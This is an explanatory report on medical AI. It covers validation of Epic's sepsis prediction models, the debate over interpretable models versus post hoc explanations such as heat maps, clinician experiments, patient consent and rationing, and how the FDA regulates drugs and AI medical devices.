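In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals used. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

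Different patients don't fully explain the gap, because the two analyses also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as beginning when doctors intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores recorded after doctors intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

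Another possible cause, mentioned in a later evaluation, is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the predictions of a model that relies on these orders partly reflect what doctors already know. The first version was a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque to outsiders mainly because it was proprietary, and its simple design did not make it reliable in new hospitals.

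Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, so it is harder to follow, but hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each retrained it. It did better than the first version at all four. The table shows each health system's results at the cut-off score that finds 60% of sepsis cases.

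| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Cut-off score | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Adjusting for sepsis rates would not have predicted these differences. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth. If the model had been as accurate at Michigan as at MetroHealth, nearly 40% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct, but only 13% were. Michigan would also have found fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off of 37. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis better when it begins before patients reach hospital than when it develops later in people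 with complicated illnesses, whom Michigan treats more often.

The result also depends heavily on the method of counting. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not retrained the second version, and reported the results in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they judged each stay by its highest score, but 0.62 when they repeatedly tested whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. There were about 6 false alerts for every true one by the first method and 24 by the second, which is closer to what doctors experience as the alerts arrive.

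In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. The area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition, although the patients and the model's scores were identical. A hospital that compares its own results with published ones can therefore attribute a difference to the model when it comes from the definition.

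The second version improves on the first, but none of these studies tested whether it saves lives. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first.

### What a local test would catch

A hospital can test a model silently by having it score current patients without showing doctors the scores. The Boston-area hospitals and the Massachusetts health system both did this with the second sepsis model. A silent test would reveal an unsuitable cut-off, too many false alarms or a drop in accuracy caused by an unfamiliar scanner. If the hospital counts every patient, the test will also reveal how often the model can't give an answer. Hospitals can find these problems without examining how the model works, and such an examination would not have revealed the dark rooms in Thailand.

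A hospital's own test of a model must include enough patients with the disease. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 patients include only about 20 cases. If the model detected 18 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 70% to 97%. Narrowing that to roughly 85% to 93% would take about 10,000 patients, which may be too many for a small hospital. The test also measures accuracy only for the period it covers. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy, but they followed the model for less than six months.

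A local test is least helpful when the hospital shares the practices that misled the model. DeGrave's thesis describes systems for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on the tube doctors insert to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so a model that recognises them could do well on ordinary records at many hospitals yet miss undiagnosed patients. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that shortcuts may also explain some of the accuracy their own networks kept at new hospitals, because the networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from those hospitals.

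Testers can catch some shared shortcuts without looking inside the system. Dutta and colleagues checked whether the sepsis model still worked before doctors acted on their own suspicions. Using one definition of sepsis, they found no loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics. But the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, another common step when doctors suspect sepsis. Researchers discovered the problem with surgical ink by running the skin cancer system before and after marking the skin. In both cases, as with the asthma rule, somebody had to think of the right thing to check.

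DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their experiments support a somewhat weaker claim, that developers need some way to identify cues a model might be using so that they can test them. The heat maps highlighted the letters and the shoulders, and altering the images then showed that both affected the output. A heat map used this way can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because the follow-up experiment can show that a highlighted cue doesn't affect the output. However, this method will miss a shortcut that the map failed to highlight and nobody thought to test.

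## What explanations do for clinicians and patients

Researchers who use a heat map to look for shortcuts in a model can test whatever the map highlights before anyone relies on the model. A doctor who sees the same map beside a patient's scan has to decide on the spot whether it is a reason to believe the output. Critics of mandatory explanation doubt that explanations help her much, and they add that requiring them can make models less accurate.

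The two objections mostly apply to different tools. An interpretable model may be less accurate than the network it replaces. A post hoc explanation leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, but it may give the doctor a false idea of how the network reached its output.

### Are readable models less accurate?

Many engineers assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in 2016 described "an inherent tension" between the two. Rudin replied in 2019 that a general trade-off is a myth. She pointed out that many models usually fit the same data about equally well. If thousands of models predict pneumonia deaths almost as accurately as the best one, some of them are probably simple enough to read. People who can read a model also notice errors in it and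 in the data, and fixing them improves the next version. Neither point guarantees that a good simple model exists for a particular task, and finding one can take more work than training a neural network.

For ordinary patient records, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with more flexible machine learning. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the two did equally well on average. In the 137 at high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by about the difference between areas under the curve of 0.80 and 0.85. Some of machine learning's apparent advantage therefore comes from biased comparisons. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that the difference is often minimal when a model uses detailed, structured medical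 data.

Readable models have a harder time matching the accuracy of black boxes on images. In 2024, Jon Donnelly and colleagues in Rudin's own group described a readable alternative to Mirai, a neural network that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. The alternative looks for places where the left and right breasts differ. A network still measures the differences, but a radiologist can see which ones raised the score. On 210,067 mammograms, the area under the curve for cancer within a year was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. This means that when comparing a woman who will develop cancer within a year with one who won't, the readable model ranks them wrongly about 21 times in 100, and Mirai about 16. That is a real loss of accuracy, though *“Just” accuracy?* cites other imaging models that did well on both accuracy and explainability.

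Rudin is right that readable models aren't necessarily less accurate, but developers have to measure the difference for each task. When there is no difference, London's charge of lethal prejudice doesn't apply. Hatherley and colleagues argue that even a less accurate readable model could be better for patients, because doctors may refuse to use an opaque one. Suppose doctors find 800 of 1,000 cancers unaided, 900 with an opaque model and 870 with a readable one. If all doctors would use the readable model but only half would use the opaque one, they would find 870 cancers with the readable model available and 850 with the opaque one. They would find more with the opaque model only if more than 70% of them used it.

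Nobody knows in general how many doctors would refuse to use unexplained AI. Abgrall and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of intensive care staff doubted, or were unsure, that AI could be used reliably in their decisions. They suggest opacity as one possible reason, but the novelty of the technology is another. A good trial result might persuade many of these staff without any explanation.

### How a heat map is made

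A heat map starts from the score that the network gave an image. In the simplest method, a program calculates how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter while the others stayed the same:

importance of a pixel = size of the change in score ÷ small change in that pixel's brightness

The program repeats this for every pixel and colours the most important ones red. Training involves a similar calculation, but for changes to the weights.

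Grad-CAM, a popular method for making heat maps, uses one of the network's last layers. By that layer, the network has reduced the image to many coarse grids, often 7 squares by 7, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much strengthening each pattern would raise the network's score, then uses those amounts as weights when it adds the grids together. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the scan. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each square of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map is too blurry to outline a small tumour. On chest X-rays, heat maps generally locate disease less precisely than radiologists do, especially when the abnormality is small or irregular.

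The simple method can also miss a cause. Suppose an X-ray has two bright spots, each with a brightness of 1, and the network's score is their sum up to a maximum of 1. Dimming one spot slightly doesn't change the score, because the other spot alone keeps it at 1. The method therefore gives both spots an importance of zero, even though the score would fall to zero if both were removed.

Even a correct map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's output. In a 2021 critique, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam discussed a map of a pneumonia X-ray whose brightest region contained cloudy lung tissue, but also part of the heart's outline and a large blood vessel. A doctor is likely to assume that the network responded to the cloudy tissue, because she would have, but the map doesn't show whether it did.

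Some methods produce maps that look convincing but barely depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Maps from some methods hardly changed and still traced the objects in the picture. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so it passed the test. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on what the network has learned, but not that they describe it correctly.

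### Ersatz understanding and false hope

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made the general case against such methods in *Science* in 2021. They describe developers training a second, simpler model to imitate the black box's outputs. The simpler model can match those outputs using different variables. For example, a network might predict kidney failure from creatinine, while the second model gets similar results from age because older patients tend to have more creatinine in their blood. A doctor who was then told that age explained the prediction would feel she understood the network better when she did not, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Rudin similarly argues that nobody would need the network if the explanation matched it perfectly.

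Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that errors are harder to trace when a product contains several black boxes, each with its own approximate explanation. They accept that researchers can use such explanations to generate ideas for testing, as DeGrave's team did. For doctors, they instead suggest a way to change the inputs and see how the output responds. This is a good suggestion, but it weakens the contrast they draw, because a doctor who sees the predicted risk fall when she enters a lower blood pressure has also received an account of the model's behaviour without seeing inside it.

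In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanations can help developers audit a model across many cases. They object to using explanations for decisions about one patient, because nobody can reliably tell whether a particular explanation is right. They would rather hospitals relied on thorough validation. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* follows them in saying that current methods cannot supply the reasons behind an individual prediction. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also worries that people trust explained AI more even when it is less accurate.

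*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report* in February 2026, argues that these explanations can be useful even though they are only approximations. Scientists learn from simplified models that are strictly false, and people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. The paper also cites an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can make such predictions has some practical understanding of the model, even if she can't describe its layers.

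The comparison with human experts is less reassuring than it sounds. A footnote in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes a hypothetical manager who cites lack of money when he rejects a proposal, but actually fears that it would change his role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money wouldn't change his decision. An explanation that wrongly attributes a patient's risk score to her blood pressure has the same defect. Lowering her blood pressure wouldn't lower the score, so it matters whether the explanation is true when a doctor is using it to decide what to change.

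The paper's other proposals are more modest. Hospitals can combine a heat map with information about who built the system, what data they used and where it performs badly. They can also require doctors to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that they are less likely to accept its answer without thinking. These measures should help, but much of the benefit might come from them rather than the heat map, and only experiments can show what the map adds.

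### Experiments with clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Participants saw two cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions either alone or with heat maps as explanations.

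For three of the six cases, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps should have been an easy warning to spot because they highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

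Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The maps recovered only about 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could be anything from no recovery to more than half the loss, but the maps clearly didn't make the biased models safe to use. The participants read case descriptions online, and clinicians at a bedside might be more careful or more hurried.

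Other experiments have tested explanations with models that were not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. They did the three conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the gain. The result was better in a 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, where heat maps made radiologists looking for lung lesions more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* relies heavily on this experiment.

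In 2025 Tirtha Chanda and colleagues reported on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed images of moles and melanomas. The researchers' AI system named the features it found, using dermatologists' terms, and showed where they were. The table compares what explanations added to the AI's predictions in these experiments.

| Task | Participants | Added accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of respiratory failure, ordinary model | 457 clinicians | 1.5 points |
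| Causes of respiratory failure, biased model | The same clinicians | 2.3 points, not significant |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Lung lesions | Radiologists | 4.7 points |
| Melanoma | 76 dermatologists | 2.8 points |

All five figures are positive, so the claim that explanations do nothing for clinicians looks too strong. But the figures are small, and the table leaves out less favourable studies. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* acknowledges experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI less critically or reduced the accuracy of people and AI working together. In another experiment, explanations that contained no information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, at low risk of bias.

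An average can also conceal opposite effects:

average effect = share of cases the AI gets right × effect on those cases + share it gets wrong × effect on those cases

Suppose an explanation makes doctors follow the AI more often, which raises their accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 15 when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the explanation raises overall accuracy by 2.7 − 1.5 = 1.2 points. At a new hospital where the AI is right in only 80% of cases, the same explanation lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points. An experiment measuring the overall effect therefore has to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit but acknowledges that its participants saw only correct advice, so it can't show whether the explanations would have helped them reject an error.

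In a 2024 experiment, Drew Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was right, doctors were correct about 93% of the time if it highlighted part of the image, and 85% if it showed similar past cases. When it was wrong, they were correct only about a quarter of the time with either explanation. Highlighting was better on average, but neither method did much to protect doctors from the AI's errors.

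The kind of explanation may matter more than whether the AI gives one at all. The imaging review also describes an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who were shown how the image would have to change to get a different answer understood and trusted the AI most. But the participants weren't medical experts, and people can feel that they understand a model when they have only ersatz understanding. For now, a hospital should treat an explanation like any other feature of a tool and ask for a trial of the tool with and without it.

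### Information for consent

Patients might be owed an explanation even if it doesn't improve a diagnosis. One argument is that they can't give informed consent to care influenced by an opaque system. Abgrall and colleagues report the concern that opacity could shift decisions from patients and doctors to algorithms, and create a new paternalism in which everyone assumes the computer is right.

Medicine's usual standard for consent is less demanding. A patient who agrees to take lithium should know how likely it is to help, what harm it can do and what else she could try, but her doctor doesn't have to explain how it works in the brain. By the same standard, if a neural network flags a woman's mammogram, she needs to know how often such flags are right, what a biopsy involves and what might happen if she waits.

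*The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) shows why these numbers may not be enough. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some patients were content to hear how effective a vaccine was and how often it caused complications. Others wanted to know what the figures meant for them. A doctor could help these patients by explaining how researchers had arrived at the figures and why she recommended the vaccine in their case.

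A doctor can do much of this for a black box too, by telling the patient how researchers tested it and where it is weak. If nobody has tested it on patients like her, consent requires the doctor to say so. A post hoc explanation that may be wrong could leave the patient less well informed. The argument from consent therefore supports a duty to disclose the evidence, and sometimes to disclose that AI was used, more than a duty to explain the network. The exception is a recommendation that depends on values, as in Holm's breast cancer case, where the patient needs to know what the system favours.

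### Reasons for rationing

The case for explanation is stronger when a system decides who gets something scarce. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* expects AI to help determine which patients get care and for how long. Unlike a misdiagnosed patient, one who loses out can complain that someone else received what she was refused. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts that accurate predictions help a health service do the most good with the organs it has, but argues that fairness also requires a procedure that people can check for bias and hold someone responsible for.

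Liver transplantation already has a readable procedure. In 2002 the US began ranking most adults on the waiting list with a score called MELD, which estimates how soon they will die without a new liver. The original formula uses three blood tests, one of which, the INR, measures how slowly blood clots:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores 17. If the laboratory made a mistake and her creatinine is really 2.0, her score should be 22, and anyone with a calculator can work out that the error lowered it by five points. Critics could also point to a flaw in the formula itself. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. A later version adds points for women.

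Babic and colleagues oppose a general requirement for explanations but make an exception for this sort of decision. If a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to ration dialysis, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate. A post hoc explanation wouldn't be enough because it only approximates the rule applied to the patient, and she needs to be able to challenge the rule itself.

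*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* offers the best reply to the view that opaque AI violates public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that political decisions should rest on reasons all citizens could accept. It argues that citizens are owed reasons for allowing a tool to be used, and that a public body that has tested the tool's accuracy and safety can give those reasons without describing how the tool works. It adds that researchers can detect bias in an opaque system. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm for selecting patients for extra care gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. They found the bias by comparing scores with health records, and traced it to the developers' decision to predict medical costs instead of illness.

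This reply works well for a health service that has to justify using a tool, but less well for a patient who wants to know why she ranks below someone else. The paper defends only "at least lower risk" tools, and a liver allocation system is not one of those. Still, accuracy matters a great deal, because a worse ranking means that more people die waiting. In a 2019 simulation, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning score would prevent about 418 deaths a year compared with MELD. Their method used decision trees, which people can at least follow step by step, so the health service might not have to choose between fairness and saving those lives.

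### Reasons between doctor and patient

Funer also argues that patients trust doctors partly because they can question them. A doctor who recommends a treatment should be able to say why she believes it is right for the patient and discuss how it fits what the patient cares about. If her only reason is that a machine recommended it, the patient has nobody to question, however accurate the machine is.

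Defenders of black boxes reply that doctors have never fully met this ideal. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Babic and colleagues note that many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, and reasonably trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts use it.

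A doctor who cites a model's test results when she recommends a biopsy has given her patient a reason, and the patient can ask about the evidence or refuse. That doctors sometimes invent reasons is a weaker defence of unexplained AI, because a patient can question a doctor and expose a bad reason. Funer accepts that accuracy is often sufficient, but considers transparency crucial for some medical decisions, perhaps most. Transparency is probably not crucial when a flagged scan leads to a biopsy, but it probably is when a model recommends stopping treatment that the doctor would have continued, unless she can find her own reasons to agree.

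### What people say they want

Surveys give conflicting answers about how much explanation matters. In UK citizens' juries, reported by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues in 2021, jurors compared three AI systems. One was right 75% of the time and came with a full explanation, another was right 95% of the time with no explanation, and the third was in between on both. The jurors put accuracy first even for a scarce resource, since one of the two healthcare scenarios was matching donated kidneys to patients. Similarly, Nussberger and colleagues found that people who had to choose favoured accuracy most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though they also thought understanding AI was more important in those conditions.

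A Danish survey seems to show the opposite. Thomas Ploug and colleagues (2021) used a conjoint design, asking 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between options that differed in several ways and inferring from their choices how much each feature mattered. A doctor's final responsibility for the decision had 46.8% of the total weight, explainability 27.3% and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Accuracy and the other features made up the rest.

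These weights depend on the choices on offer:

weight of a feature = gap in appeal between its best and worst versions ÷ sum of the gaps for all features

If the systems on offer differ only slightly in accuracy, even people who care a lot about accuracy will give it little weight. The British jurors chose between systems whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points, so the two results may be compatible.

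In the largest recent survey, published in 2025, Felix Busch and colleagues polled 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was slightly less accurate. The size of the accuracy gap may also explain this result. "Slightly" could mean one or 20 extra missed cancers in 1,000, and respondents who imagined different numbers were judging different trade-offs.

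People may also want explanations from AI because they overestimate how well they understand how doctors make decisions. Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge (2021) asked people to rate their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm diagnoses skin cancer, then to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Ratings fell for both, but more for the doctor. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm after reading a brief description of how it worked. Such descriptions could help a company attract customers, but the experiments don't show that people learned enough to tell a good algorithm from a bad one.

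When a trade-off is for the people affected to decide, their preferences are good evidence about how to make it. If patients on a transplant list would accept a slightly less accurate ranking in return for one they can check, a health service has reason to take that into account. But a survey can't establish how much accuracy the checkable ranking would lose, or whether a heat map accurately reflects how the network works, and respondents usually have to take both on trust. Even if most patients don't want reasons, a patient who does still has a claim to them. Her doctor can still use the more accurate tool for most diagnoses, provided the doctor answers her questions about the evidence and tells her what nobody knows.

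## How regulators oversee drugs and medical AI

A doctor who can't explain how a drug works can still tell her patient that a regulator has checked the evidence for it. In the US, that regulator is the FDA, and since 1962 the law has required companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it. The FDA also reviews many medical AI tools, but it usually asks for much less evidence than it does for drugs.

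### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company first tests a compound in cells and animals to see whether it is safe enough to try in people. It sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to object before human trials begin. Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and study safety and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit and a suitable dose in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, which are usually randomised and may enrol thousands, test whether the drug works. *Labeling of an investigational new drug*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, prohibits the company from describing the drug as safe or effective for the use under study during this time.

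To win approval, the company needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect when used as labeled. A trial normally needs a valid comparison group, precautions against bias and a well-defined endpoint. The FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, so a more dangerous drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

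The FDA approves a drug's label as well as the drug. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes the label as based on the agency's analysis of the company's application. The label states the conditions the drug is approved to treat, the dose and the known risks. The approved conditions limit what the company may advertise, but doctors may legally prescribe the drug for others. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about one in five American prescriptions for common drugs were for these off-label uses, most of which had little scientific support. If London's proposal to restrict each AI system to its validated tasks also bound doctors, it would be stricter than the rule for drugs.

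The company must also show that it can make the drug consistently. It tests each batch for identity, strength and purity, and the FDA inspects its factories. Software is easier to copy exactly, but a developer can update it at every hospital overnight.

Once the drug is on sale, the company has 15 days to report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Doctors and patients can also submit reports. The FDA can order further studies, add warnings to the label or withdraw its approval.

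### What the rules say about mechanisms

The definition of substantial evidence does not require anyone to know how a drug works. The application rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require the company to name the drug's pharmacologic class and discuss the scientific rationale for the drug. But that rationale can be a reasonable hypothesis, and trials still have to establish the effect.

The standard drug label has a numbered section for mechanism of action. If the mechanism is unknown, the regulations in the eCFR require the company to state that on both older and newer labels, as lithium's label does. The law therefore requires companies to disclose that a mechanism is unknown but doesn't forbid them to sell the drug for that reason, which supports the writers who cite drugs as a precedent for unexplained AI. An unknown mechanism can still make approval harder under the FDA's latest policy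 on trials.

### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results in a related disease. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the usual requirement. The FDA issued draft guidance to this effect in June and took comments until 22 September. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

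The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds. Glance's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026) cites an analysis in which more than half of the new drugs approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial (a trial meant to establish that the drug works). Still, former senior FDA officials raised concerns in Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

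Requiring a second trial makes a useless drug much less likely to pass by luck. Prasad and Makary calculate that such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial but only a 0.06% chance (0.025²) of passing two. The table extends the earlier calculation for a strong trial (90% power) to drugs that have to pass two trials.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
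|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Requiring two successful trials also means rejecting more effective drugs. An effective drug would fail a single trial 10% of the time and at least one of two trials 19% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the trials don't share a flaw. According to the FDA draft, two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than exact copies, because a hidden weakness in one is less likely to affect the other.

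Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology can often replace the second trial, since companies now know much more about what their drugs do in the body. They would still consider asking for more trials if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action". The draft guidance similarly warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when scientists understand the disease and the drug poorly. By this reasoning, a company may sell an unexplained treatment but may need stronger trial evidence than a company that can explain its drug. If the FDA treated black-box AI like an unexplained drug, AI developers might also need stronger trial evidence.

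The drug Relyvrio shows the risk of relying on one trial. In 2022, the FDA approved it for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), based mainly on one trial with 137 patients. ALS is a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug's label stated that its mechanism was unknown. In 2024, a trial with 664 patients found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug. The FDA had been unusually flexible because patients were dying and had few alternatives, so Relyvrio is not typical of drugs approved after one trial.

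### How often approved drugs turn out badly

Prasad and Makary concede that, even when two trials were the default, the FDA approved numerous drugs that later proved unsafe or ineffective. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years after the FDA approved them between 2001 and 2010. The FDA took significant safety action on 71 of them (32%). It added 61 boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a label, and issued 59 safety communications. Companies withdrew three drugs. The first action typically came about four years after approval. Problems were more common among psychiatric drugs and drugs with accelerated approval.

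In most of these actions, doctors were instructed to use a drug more carefully, and only about 1% of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. The figures still show that approval is partly provisional and that medicine relies on people continuing to look for harm.

Some approved drugs turn out not to work. Fewer than half of the accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined had shown a clinical benefit in later trials. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 and withdrew approval only in 2023, four years after a larger trial found no benefit. A fair comparison for AI is therefore a drug approval system that regularly makes mistakes and sometimes takes years to correct them.

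### How an AI device reaches the market

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Makers often show equivalence by testing the software on stored images, without a trial in which doctors use it to treat patients. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in 2025 (96%) were cleared this way.

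The new device's predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older device, which may have been cleared the same way. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains in 2023 and found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied descended from devices that didn't use AI. Small losses could also add up. If the first device finds 90 of every 100 cancers, and the FDA accepts 2 fewer with each new device, sensitivity falls to 80% after five generations, though each comparison would show a loss of only 2 percentage points.

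A maker with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if the device's risk is low or moderate. The FDA then creates a new category of device and sets conditions for it, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate. The system for diabetic eye disease that Abràmoff and colleagues tested took this route in 2018, so its prospective study also helped competitors, who could use the system as a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the closest equivalent to drug approval, but very few AI devices go through it. In the second quarter of 2026 the FDA authorised 86 AI devices, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

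Makers normally need a new clearance before they change a device significantly. Since 2022, the law has also let them submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without another submission. Innolitics found that 12 of the 86 records mentioned such a plan. These plans are useful because a model may need retraining when scanners or patients change. Drug companies have no similar freedom to alter a molecule. But after a change, the accuracy figures a hospital has read may describe an earlier version, and the maker itself checks the new one.

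### Whether any device uses a language model

The FDA's list held 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). Most are for radiology (MedTech Dive, 2026).

The Medical Futurist says that none of them uses generative AI, which produces text or images, or runs on a large language model. A government spokesperson also told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. But on 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared an app called UpDoc, 85 days after receiving the application. Its maker advertises it as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

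UpDoc's design may explain the discrepancy. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives its intended use as managing medication for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the app uses a language model to converse with the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan that the patient's doctor has set. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators, so it may regard the calculator as the device and the language model as a way for patients to interact with it. UpDoc is a cleared product that contains a language model, but the FDA hasn't yet authorised a language model to diagnose patients or choose treatments by itself.

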